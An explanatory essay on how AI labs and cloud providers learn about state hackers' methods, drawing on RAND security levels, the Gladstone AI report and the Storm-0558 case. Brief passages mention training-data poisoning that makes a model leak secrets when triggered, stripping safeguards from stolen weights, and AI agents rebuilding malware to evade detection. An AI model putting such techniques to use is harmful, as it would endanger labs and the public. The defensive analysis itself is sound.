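# How private AI labs and cloud providers learn about state adversaries' attack methods

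## State attackers, their targets, and what it means to know an attack method

AI labs are the private companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Cloud providers own or run the computers that labs and other customers use to train and serve those models. Both hold things that foreign governments want, and a state actor (an intelligence service, a military unit or a group working for one) may attack them using methods that only other governments know about. Anyone who builds or guards the models has a practical interest in how the firms can learn about such methods and how far they can protect themselves without that knowledge.

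On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading labs, at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A lab at level 3 can probably keep out a criminal gang but should not expect to keep out a capable intelligence service determined to get in.

The rating comes from two unnamed people, and Reuters, whose account Daily Sabah carried, could not verify it. But there is evidence on the record to support it. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods. The company added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level. Since level 3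 covers insiders as well as criminal groups, the admission fits "just below 3" better than it fits 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both firms' practices, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", though none of these accounts reports a theft.

Rosen also said that the labs need access to classified threat assessments. This assumes they lack something only governments have, a claim that the consultancy Gladstone AI has taken further. Whether it is true depends a good deal on what a state is after and on what "knowing" an attack method means.

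### What a state would want from a lab

The obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, according to figures cited in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the study in which RAND (2024) set out its five levels. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. To use them, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. The study put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of one.

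A stolen copy also runs without supervision. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out that a thief could run the model without the safeguards its developer applies to the commercial version. Many safeguards are built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary could remove these and pass on an unrestricted version.

An attacker who steals a training method, rather than a single model, can apply it to every model they train afterwards, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to do so. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Training methods are also harder to guard than model weights. Weights are enormous files that a lab can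 keep in a few places, but a good idea may be simple enough to explain in a phone call. Experts at RAND's workshop worried most about staff who talk too freely or whom a foreign service recruits.

Anthropic treats both its model weights and its research secrets as targets. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its "algorithmic secrets". Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He put the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, which gives some idea of how much a successful theft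 could be worth.

Labs now also hold research results that directly interest spies. In the week of the Financial Times report, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a significant threat to encryption, though US authorities said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. ProtoThema notes that foreign services may already be storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Being able to read those messages would be reason enough to steal such a discovery.

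A state might instead want to damage a lab's work, for instance by corrupting a model's training data or disabling a data centre. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a mix of sabotage and theft that worries security staff at the labs. An adversary could plant training data that makes the finished model leak secrets when triggered. RAND's 2024 study deliberately left sabotage out. Its ratings therefore measure only resistance to theft, and a lab at level 3 could be better or worse protected against sabotage than against theft.

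### How labs and their suppliers depend on one another

A lab that rents its computers can watch what its own staff and software do. The cloud provider controls the machines and the network underneath, and the company that built the data centre chose much of the equipment in it. Evidence of an attack may be spread across all three, so each firm may see too little of it to recognise the method.

Labs and cloud providers depend on each other for security. A lab with a small security team gets a good deal of protection from using a large provider's infrastructure, which RAND lists as an ordinary level 1 measure. But the provider also runs whatever the lab's staff and customers load onto its machines, and an intruder may get in with a stolen lab password. At level 3, RAND expects the organisation to monitor and secure its full supply chain, including air conditioners. At level 4, the critical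 protections have to be in hardware, which may change how companies set up data centres. For the top level, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities, which require many decisions before a lab moves in.

Outsiders with legitimate access are already a weak point. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay that also put the leading labs at about level 3, describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026. An unauthorised group reached the company's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor, which is not the same as stealing the model's weights. Anthropic has since begun to replace third-party software with its own.

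### Methods, traces, weaknesses and motives

Security specialists describe how an attacker works in terms of tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, a technique is a general method for achieving it, and a procedure is the particular way one attacker carries out that method. For a spy targeting a lab, the tactic might be to gain a first foothold in its network, the technique to send a deceptive email, and the procedure to always pose as a conference organiser.

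An indicator is a trace of one attack, such as the internet address the email came from or the digital fingerprint of a file attached to it. A vulnerability is a weakness on the defender's side, which in this example might be a login page that asks only for a password. Fixing it shuts out every attacker who relied on it. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed.

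Knowing a state's motive is also different from knowing its method. A firm can be quite sure that a foreign service wants its weights without knowing how the service would try to get them. The December reporting on OpenAI and Anthropic mostly gives good grounds for thinking that states want the models and might well get them, but it describes no method.

In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco explained why the distinction between traces and methods matters. His "pyramid of pain" ranks what a defender can know about an attacker by how much trouble the attacker has when the defender acts on it. File fingerprints are at the bottom, because changing a single byte of a file changes its fingerprint. Internet addresses come next, then domain names, which take a little time or money to replace. Above them are the traces that an attacker's software leaves on machines and networks, and then the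 tools themselves, for which the attacker has to write or buy replacements. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are at the top. An attacker whose methods the defender recognises has to learn to work differently, which can take months of development and retraining.

In the email example, if the lab blocks the sender's address, the spy can replace it in an afternoon. Requiring a physical security key for every login makes stolen passwords much less useful, even if the spy switches to a new address.

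The ranking is less reassuring when the attacker is a state. Behaviour is harder to recognise than an address because honest employees also log in at odd hours and copy large files, so a defender who searches for it will raise more false alarms. A state agency with hundreds of specialists can also keep a second method in reserve, so losing one hurts it less than it would hurt a criminal group.

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, the standard public catalogue of TTPs. ATT&CK groups techniques by the tactics they serve. Its entries include examples of groups that have used a technique and advice on detecting or countering it. A companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems and includes researchers' demonstrations as well as real incidents. Nevo and colleagues drew on both for their RAND study but made their own list,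 to focus on the theft of weights and to spare readers outside the security industry the extra terminology. Both catalogues depend heavily on what someone has detected and published, so they generally omit methods that only an intelligence agency has noticed.

### Four degrees of knowing

A foreign intelligence service might get one of its own people hired by an AI lab, a method Nevo and colleagues call candidate placement. A firm can know about this in at least four senses, and people who argue about what firms know tend to mix these senses up.

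Most people know that a state could plant an employee inside a company. Knowing only that this is possible is enough to make a security chief ask what such an employee could access.

It is much harder to know that a given state has the method, meaning that a particular intelligence service has people with the right degrees and believable work histories, and officers who can run them. The evidence is likely to be secret, because it may come from a defector or an intercepted message that publication would expose. This knowledge mostly helps a lab set priorities, such as whether to spend next year's money on vetting or on something else.

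If a competitor discovered such a person among its engineers, every other lab would want to know the same day, because the method would be in use against firms like theirs. But the competitor might have reasons to keep quiet.

Recruiters and engineers can use knowledge of how to detect or block the method. If the competitor shares only indicators, such as the engineer's name and email address, the next planted applicant will have new ones. If it explains which inconsistencies in the work history exposed the engineer, other labs can look for the same pattern. A lab can also set up its systems so that no employee acting alone can copy the weights, so a planted employee gains far less.

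A lab can adopt that last measure without any secret knowledge, even of whether a state has ever tried candidate placement. The measure works just as well against an employee who has taken a bribe or bears a grudge. Conversely, a classified briefing that a certain state is placing people in labs does little to help recruiters if it doesn't explain how to spot them. When firms lack knowledge of state methods, the effect on their security depends on which degree of knowledge is missing and whether the defence in question requires it.

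### RAND's attackers, levels and feasibility scores

RAND's 2024 study is the usual reference in these arguments. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including six government national security staff and fourteen senior people at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to get at model weights, which they call attack vectors, in nine categories ranging from unpatched software to bribery to a military takeover of the building.

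The study listed an attack vector if there was evidence that somebody had used it in the real world, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely. It also listed a small number of advanced state methods because several experts testified that real cases existed, even though nobody could point to public evidence. Those entries made a little non-public knowledge public, but readers learn only that the methods are possible, and they have to take the word of experts who could not show their evidence.

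"Securing AI Model Weights" also sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC), based on the resources they can commit to a single operation, and defines a corresponding security level (SL) for each class.

| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
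| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 people from varied professions, for a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
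| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, for years, with access built up over decades | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

OC4 differs from OC3 mainly in that a state operation has legal cover at home and can intercept communications infrastructure; money matters less. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only a handful. OC5 operators have expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, which a private firm cannot learn from published work. The definition of SL5 is correspondingly more cautious than those of the lower security levels. A system at SL1 through SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, or most of it, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most such operations.

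RAND lists protective measures for each level, but it offered them as guidance and warned that judging which level a real system meets is difficult and even controversial. Labs have used the levels loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" and calls the qualifier vague. That developer says it means the level's goals, not the listed measures. The rating in the Financial Times calls for similar caution, because two careful assessors could rate the same lab one level apart.

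The study's feasibility table scores each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, with each score covering a 20-percentage-point range in the probability of success. Candidate placement scores 1 for amateurs, opportunists and crime syndicates, or at most a 20 per cent chance of success. It scores 3 for a standard state operation, or 40 to 60 per cent, and 5 for a top-priority one, or over 80 per cent. Social engineering, which means tricking staff into giving up access, already scores 3 for amateurs and 5 for crime syndicates. Firms can learn about social engineering from everyday crime, but they will mostly have to learn about candidate placement from states' own operations. The study rates eight vectors as likely infeasible for all attackers below OC4 and feasible for those above it.

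These scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with level 1 protection, so "over 80 per cent" is not the chance of planting a spy in Anthropic today. Success means one real step towards the weights, and several more may remain. Each score also covers only a single operation. If each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, three independent attempts have a seven in eight chance of succeeding at least once. The scores are a "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than calculated averages, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors.

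The authors acknowledge that little public evidence supports the OC5 column. Many of the national security experts they consulted said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. An estimate based only on detected attacks would therefore understate both what states can do and how often they do it, and the authors assume that some methods are unknown even to security experts. They are also wary of judging an attack by its price, because a state that has already built a capability spends little to use it again.

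The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state classes. They differed most over physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and other matters outside ordinary computer security. Some told RAND that the level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND itself judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet attainable, and expected that reaching it would take years and probably require help from the national security community. Some of the experts' disagreement may exist because only some of them had experience of secret work, but the published scores do not show how much.

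## The argument that private firms cannot know what states can do

Gladstone AI is a consultancy that advises the US government on the security risks of AI. Its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, spent a year working out how the United States could protect a government-backed project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Harris and Harris (2025) wrote in *America's Superintelligence Project* that hostile states' tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are more advanced than the companies involved "can know". Those companies are AI labs, chip designers, data-centre suppliers and the largest cloud providers, known as "hyperscalers".

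Saying that firms cannot know what states can do is a stronger claim than saying that they don't know. A firm that doesn't know something can read more or hire better people, but if it cannot know, someone with access to secrets has to tell it or do part of the work for it. The brothers recommend both. They want intelligence agencies to help design data centres, and even AI chips, from the start. They also want the government to send labs regular threat intelligence and to declassify useful information quickly. Sharing this information would be pointless if firms could never learn, so the brothers' claim is best read as being about what firms can find out by themselves under present arrangements.

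The brothers make each part of this argument in their report and interviews but never set it out step by step. States have unpublished attack methods, and a firm sees only the methods that have been published or that it catches in use. The attacks it catches tend to be the clumsy ones, so even a careful firm underestimates its opponents. Meanwhile, it is putting up buildings and ordering chips, decisions it cannot cheaply undo when it learns more.

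### How secret the methods are

States almost certainly have unpublished methods. RAND gives many examples of states that developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. It also found that some senior security experts either had never heard of certain state tools or assumed they could not work. According to a newspaper report that RAND cites, American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Probably not all the methods they used have since appeared in a public catalogue.

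Harris and Harris heard much the same from the attackers' side. Former intelligence officers told them about ways to tamper with equipment before it reaches a data centre. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview about the report on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Jeremie Harris said that a "minuscule" group of people know the relevant methods, even within elite special forces and intelligence units. He said that one technique known to that group could make a security plan worthless, even if the plan looked sound to everyone else.

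Yet RAND had public evidence for most of the attack vectors it listed, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later listed 44 ways to get at training methods. Outsiders can compile such lists, so the secret information adds mostly detail. A lab can learn from RAND's list that attackers compromise the equipment an organisation buys, but not which component a particular intelligence service has learned to compromise, or whether an inspection would find the change. The list also doesn't settle how capable the top state attackers are, which a lab needs to know when deciding how much to spend on an expensive defence.

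State methods also become less secret over time. RAND's examples of badly breached organisations include the CIA, and WikiLeaks said in 2017 that it had obtained the agency's hacking tools. Intelligence officials told Harris and Harris that states train and back criminal and other non-state groups, which can then use methods that most analysts associate only with governments. Harris and Harris conclude that a firm worried only about criminals still needs many of the protections RAND reserves for levels 4 and 5. But when a state shares a method with many groups, it is used on more victims, and one of them is more likely to notice it. Probably only the newest and most closely held methods stay unknown to firms for long.

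### What firms see and what they miss

Firms can hire people who used to attack targets like theirs for a government, so the weakest part of the argument is the idea that a firm sees only what others publish and what it catches itself. The Harris brothers, who are private consultants, learned much of what they know by interviewing former operators and walking round a data centre with them. They recommend that data-centre builders do something similar at the design stage. Hiring former officers gives a firm more knowledge than the argument implies, but not everything a government has, because secrecy rules may still bind them and what they know goes out of date.

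Firms sometimes describe a state's methods in public before governments do. In December 2025, American and Canadian agencies issued an advisory about Brickstorm, malicious software that Chinese-linked hackers had used to stay inside government and information technology networks. AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers use back door for potential 'sabotage,' US and Canada say* notes that Google had reported responding to Brickstorm intrusions in September. The agencies may have known about the software before then, since an advisory shows only when they chose to publish. The advisory also shows that intruders can go undisturbed for more than a year, as the hackers entered one company in April 2024 and still had access in September 2025.

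The attacks that firms catch are a biased sample. Suppose a foreign service runs 80 crude operations and 20 refined ones, and its victims catch half of the crude ones but only one in twenty of the refined ones. The victims will catch 40 crude attacks and one refined attack, so refined methods make up a fifth of the service's work but only about 2 per cent of what the victims learn about. A firm cannot work out the real rates from its own records, so it can know that it is underestimating its opponents but not by how much.

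Jeremie Harris gave another reason for the bias. He said a state will use the least advanced capability that achieves its goal, because every attack teaches the victim something. Outsiders can therefore see the minimum China is capable of, but not the maximum.

If that is right, it also weakens the case for secret knowledge, at least for now. An intelligence service can steal a poorly protected lab's weights with publicly known methods, so it has no need to risk its best ones. Secret knowledge matters most once a lab can defend against the public methods, and the leading labs' reported ratings suggest that they cannot yet do so. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who pointed out that criminal gangs had already hacked the chipmaker Nvidia and reached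 its intellectual property, and that China's intelligence services are far more capable than those gangs.

### Decisions that are hard to undo

The Harris brothers call a decision that a firm cannot cheaply reverse a "one-way door". They told The Cognitive Revolution that a data centre takes about 18 months to build, so sites begun when their report came out in April 2025 would open around October 2025. Chips take even longer to design. An AI security expert who often works with the labs told the brothers that level 4 protection would take at least a year and a half to two years to put in place, and that level 5 would almost certainly require new buildings. Edouard Harris warned in TIME of dozens of sites becoming "stranded assets that can't be retrofitted".

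Some of this is hard to dispute. If the computers in a hall are so close to the outer wall that someone there might pick up stray signals, the owner has to rebuild the hall to add space. Operators the brothers interviewed said that some data-centre parts have no supplier outside China, and a buyer cannot change that in a few months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise advise organisations that may one day need the top two levels to start planning their buildings, staff vetting and supply-chain checks now.

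The brothers are less consistent about whether owners can secure a finished building. They write that security against China "can't be retrofitted", based on preliminary findings by several teams. Elsewhere they write that if the need becomes clear late, urgent retrofitting will be the only choice. Their most alarming example, a cheap attack that could close a very expensive site, also has a cheap fix. The argument about irreversible decisions is therefore strong for floor plans, chips and single-source parts, but much weaker for software, staff procedures and equipment that can be added later.

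### The evidence behind the report

Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence officers, former state hackers, lab researchers and executives, and data centre designers and builders. The group also included constitutional lawyers and export control experts, who would have had little to say about attack methods, and the brothers don't say how many came from each profession. RAND interviewed fewer people, but it gave those numbers and printed its interview questions. Without that information, readers of the Gladstone report often cannot tell how many sources a claim has.

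Some of the evidence came from a visit in November 2024, when the brothers joined a team of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals at a data centre that housed AI computers for a hyperscaler. The visitors asked about things a security audit might skip, such as who made the fire alarms and which company built the site. One operator judged that an attacker with the necessary parts could destroy a key component for under $20,000. The brothers asked the site's head of security how long repairs would take, and he answered, "A year? Six months at least." They concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could close a $2 billion site for more than six months.

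That estimate combines a cost suggested by one man with a repair time suggested by another. Both knew their subject, and the repair time is plausible because many data-centre components are on back-order for years, but nobody tested the attack. The figures were also different on the podcast, where the site was worth $10 billion and the attack cost "$30", which may be a slip for $30,000. The brothers add that every widely cited assessment they know of had overlooked this threat. RAND's assessment covered only theft, so it did not consider such an attack.

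The visit may not support the claim that private firms cannot know what states can do. The operators spotted the weakness by walking around and asking questions. Edouard Harris himself said that the attack would not take a state, just a smart person with some time and money. The fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which is very little for a $2 billion site. This suggests that the owner had never asked an experienced attacker to look at the building. That is a serious failing, but it involves no secret that a private firm could not have learned.

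Any evidence for the stronger claim is in passages that the brothers blacked out. They randomised the length of the gaps so that readers could not guess the missing words. Their sources had asked them to withhold the details because the weaknesses still existed. Publishing those details would have been reckless, but without them the public has to take the central claim on trust. The brothers told TIME that an unredacted version had circulated inside the White House, which did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

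Nearly all their sources are anonymous too. The statement that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab closely follows one former defence official's opinion. The brothers also told TIME about two incidents they had learned of from officials and data-centre operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a leading American technology company's AI data centre. In the other, an attack on a component at a similar site would have shut the site down for months if it had worked. These incidents would be better evidence than any estimate, but Perrigo names neither the companies nor the attackers.

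Gladstone AI has a commercial interest in the subject. Besides its government consulting, it offers AI training and a platform for monitoring AI advances, according to Craft's company database entry, *Gladstone AI*. The report repeatedly offers further briefings on request. Such a firm gains when officials worry about AI security, though it would lose credibility with them if its classified-sounding claims proved wrong. The brothers are fairly open about the limits of their work. Jeremie Harris said on the podcast that nobody has the full picture, and his brother hoped publishing would prompt specialists to point out mistakes.

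The report gives good reason to believe that firms lack important knowledge, but much less reason to believe that they could not get most of it by asking the right people.

### Ignorance or lack of incentive

Harris and Harris wrote that most lab executives don't take into account how effective state espionage can be. One of their sources, a former OpenAI researcher, replied in a comment they printed as a footnote that the company's leaders understand the danger and don't care. He argued that nobody will fire them for bad security, whereas slowing down to improve it could make them lose the race to build the most powerful AI. He expected the US government to punish them lightly at most. He called this a guess and said he had no direct knowledge of what the leaders were thinking.

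Another former OpenAI researcher told the brothers he knew of a flaw that could give people access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. He later learned of a second flaw, which would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. Testers had already found it and recorded it in the company's internal documents and chat channels. He said security staff and managers knew about both flaws and left them unfixed for months. OpenAI told TIME that the claims "appear outdated" and that a board committee oversees its security programme. If the researcher is right, a classified briefing would have made no difference, because the company already knew about the flaws.

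The data-centre weakness looks more like real ignorance, since an owner who knew that a few hundred thousand dollars could protect a $2 billion site would presumably spend the money. But incentives may explain that ignorance. The brothers found that data-centre operators take their security requirements mostly from customer contracts, because the industry has no common standard. An operator whose customers never ask about foreign sabotage has little reason to pay former special forces to look for it.

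If firms don't know what states can do, the government should tell them more, but if they lack incentive, it needs some way to make them act on what they already know. A separate RAND study looked at how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors get companies to follow security rules. It found that such a system needs capable institutions to run it, clear requirements, checks on whether firms meet them, and penalties for those that don't.

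Neither explanation fits every firm. Anthropic recently decided to delay training its next model, partly to protect its weights, which suggests that at least one lab will make a real sacrifice for security without a law requiring it. But neglect is a better explanation than secrecy for the flaws that outsiders have been able to describe in public.

### Breaches at agencies that know the methods

The CIA and FBI presumably know far more about Chinese hacking than any AI lab, but this knowledge has not kept hackers out of every system the two agencies use. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported, citing US officials, that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several government agencies (Reuters, in Khaleej Times, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). The hackers used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks and can target many organisations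 in quick succession.

The affected systems were an unclassified one that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public information, the FBI's National Crime Information Center, and systems at the Agriculture Department. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* adds that a Chinese engineer had released Artex that summer to help organisations defend themselves, and that hackers then adapted it. Artex was already publicly known when the New York Times published its story. The security company CrowdStrike had described its use against more than 200 organisations in October, and the FBI, Microsoft and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had issued warnings in November.

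Those warnings may have come too late for some of the victims. But according to Business Standard's *China-linked hackers likely used AI to breach sensitive FBI, CIA networks*, tools like Artex work by flooding a target with attempts to exploit known flaws that its owner hasn't fixed. To stop that, a defender needs to install updates quickly on every machine, which requires no secret intelligence but is dull and hard to do completely in a large organisation.

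The case is limited evidence. Officials said only that they were "more confident" of a Chinese link, and China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation. The extent of the damage is also unclear. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* cites an American official as saying that the CIA case involved no classified information. An intelligence agency probably guards its classified networks far better than an unclassified research tool, so the breaches don't show how well it can defend a system when it uses everything it knows.

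Harris and Harris could reply that they claimed only that labs need this knowledge to protect themselves against states, not that it was enough. The breaches don't refute that, but they suggest that a lab with unpatched machines should fix them first. The FBI found that intruders using Artex had in some cases gained privileged access in less than three hours, and patching will help such a lab more against an attacker that fast than a secret briefing will.

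### What governments don't know about labs

A former lab researcher told Harris and Harris that the government, in turn, doesn't really know what goes on inside the labs, and that labs try to crack down on researchers they suspect of talking to it. Dozens of people in government and at the labs complained to the brothers that company policy teams filter what officials hear. Chinese intelligence agencies are free to spy on American companies but American agencies are not, so the brothers think China may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does.

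Most of this comes from former employees and other people with a grievance, and the brothers acknowledge that labs and national security agencies have been working together more closely. But outsiders still struggle to assess labs' security. When the Financial Times reported on the subject in December 2026, Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems. According to Khaleej Times, the company also said that it discloses little about its security controls because the details would help attackers. That is a sensible reason, but it means outsiders have to rate a lab's defences without seeing them. On the same day, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to get access to developers' internal systems.

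Because of these two gaps, neither side alone can draw up a realistic threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and how they could get it. The government may know that a foreign service can tamper with a certain make of component, but not which labs have installed it or what an attacker could reach from it. The labs could find out both in an afternoon, but they have had no reason to look.

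## What firms discover from attacks on themselves and their customers

A firm that catches a state attacking it or one of its customers can learn the state's methods without government help. How much it learns depends on what its machines record, who looks at the records and how long the firm keeps them.

### From a log entry to a known method

Suppose a spy has stolen an engineer's password at an AI lab and uses it to copy research files. The lab's systems first have to record the login and the copying in their logs. A person or a program then has to notice something odd, perhaps that the engineer has never opened those files before. An investigator works out how the spy got the password and what else they took. Analysts compare the intrusion with earlier ones and group those that share servers, tools or habits into a cluster, which they treat as one attacker's work. With enough evidence,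 they attribute the cluster to a state. Engineers also write a detection rule, which raises an alarm when anyone behaves the same way, and they can do so without knowing which state was responsible.

A careful state actor can frustrate the lab at every stage, beginning with the logs. Firms usually monitor laptops and servers with security software, but that software often can't run on the devices that connect a network to the internet or on hypervisors, the programs that divide one physical machine into several virtual ones. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes espionage groups that work from these systems because hardly anyone monitors them. Mandiant, owned by Google, investigates break-ins for clients, so it sees many cases in which defences failed.

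Even where logs exist, a spy who uses an engineer's password and the software already on the machine looks much like that engineer. Suppose an alarm goes off for one harmless login in 10,000. At a company with a million logins a day, staff would have to check 100 false alarms a day to find an intrusion that might happen once a year. If they make the alarm less sensitive to save time, a patient spy can avoid setting it off.

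Investigators may then find that the evidence is gone, because firms commonly delete logs after 90 days and some intruders clear them. But intrusions involving Brickstorm, malware linked to China, lasted 393 days on average in Mandiant's cases. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that keeping logs for the usual 90 days leaves a firm unable to see how such an intruder got in, which is what other firms most need to know.

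Clustering works best when an attacker has distinctive habits. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), a study of how well behaviour alone identifies an attacking group, notes that some groups can be distinguished only by their combination of common behaviours. The more of these an analyst has to see before recognising the group, the more likely an attack is to go unattributed. Skill used to be a clue too, since few criminals could run a complex operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that skill no longer reliably shows who is behind an attack, because AI lets individuals do what used to take a team.

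A detection rule may not work for long either. Anthropic caught a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malicious software. When one did, the agents rebuilt the software until the product no longer recognised it. A rule based on behaviour should still work after such changes, but only if the firm collects logs of that behaviour.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

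In the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time before anyone noticed the attacker was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. SecurityWeek gives the 2015 median as 146 days, but the drop since then overstates how much detection has improved, because criminals who want a ransom have to tell their victims. In 44 per cent of ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker. For espionage, the median was 122 days. If the espionage victims had kept their logs for only 90 days, at least half would have had no record of the initial break-in by the time it was discovered.

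The median was also 122 days for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. This scheme is a form of candidate placement, which RAND scored as hard for anyone but a state. Firms now know a good deal about the scheme because it has happened to so many of them.

Across all of Mandiant's 2025 cases, 52 per cent of victims found the intrusion themselves, 34 per cent heard of it from an outside organisation and 14 per cent heard from the attacker. Excluding the cases in which the attacker made contact, about four in ten victims learned of the intrusion from an outside organisation.

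Some state actors have stayed in networks much longer. In February 2024 American and allied agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that hackers who appeared to be in China had spent almost ten years inside the network of Nortel, a Canadian telecoms company. None of these figures includes undetected intrusions.

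### How a customer caught Storm-0558

In May 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email in Microsoft's cloud. It got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and about 500 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's official inquiry report, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

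The group had a signing key, a secret that a cloud service uses to confirm that someone has logged in properly. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and had meant to retire it in 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the group also use it to open business and government mailboxes while appearing to be legitimate users.

Microsoft learned of the intrusion from a customer, the State Department. On 15 June the department's security staff noticed unusual mailbox activity, and the next day an alarm they had built, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alarm relied on a log of every time anyone opened a mail item, which Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had paid for that licence, and few organisations that had the log studied it closely. The department had used three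 years' experience of suspicious access to its mailboxes to work out which programs normally opened them. The alarm had been wrong before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft that Friday.

Microsoft soon recognised servers that it associated with Storm-0558, so it knew who the intruders were well before it knew how they were getting in. It first assumed that they had stolen passwords or infected devices, as intruders usually do. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, which did not help. Microsoft did not discover until 26 June, ten days after the State Department's call, that the intruders were using one of its own keys to forge proof of login.

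That discovery made the rest of the search much easier. Once Microsoft had disabled the key, anyone still trying to use it had to be an intruder, and Microsoft could search its logs for other logins the key had signed. It came to believe it had identified everyone the group had targeted.

But Microsoft never found out how Storm-0558 got the key. Its staff drew up 46 hypotheses, from a dishonest insider to a quantum computer able to break encryption. In September 2023 the company said the key had most probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed, but it later admitted that it had found no such file. Nine months after the discovery it was still investigating. Microsoft had learned how the group used the key, but a lab with its own secrets to guard would mostly want to know how the group stole it.

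Luck also played a part. Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption of Storm-0558's servers had forced the group to use cruder ones, which were easier to identify. With its usual servers, it might have stayed anonymous for longer.

Microsoft had good reason to expect a state to go after its signing keys before Storm-0558 stole one. Google linked Storm-0558 to the hackers who broke into Google and dozens of other companies in 2009, and who had shown a close interest in how firms manage login keys. The security industry also ties the group to the 2011 theft of secret authentication keys from the company RSA. Yet Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021, after an outage, and had no alarm to warn staff when a key was too old.

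### How much the largest providers can see

Microsoft, Google and Amazon each host a vast number of customers and employ their own threat-intelligence teams. A trace of an attack that one customer would overlook may stand out if it appears at fifty, and a provider that learns a new method from one victim can search for it among its other customers. This is the main reason to think the largest providers know as much as governments do about attacks in progress.

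Although Microsoft failed to notice the Storm-0558 intrusion, only it could identify most of the victims. The FBI told the inquiry that the company had been critically important to its understanding of who the targets were and how the intruders got in. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried to reproduce the attack but couldn't forge the logins because it didn't have the key. When CISA contacted Microsoft about the test, it learned that the company had already watched CISA run it.

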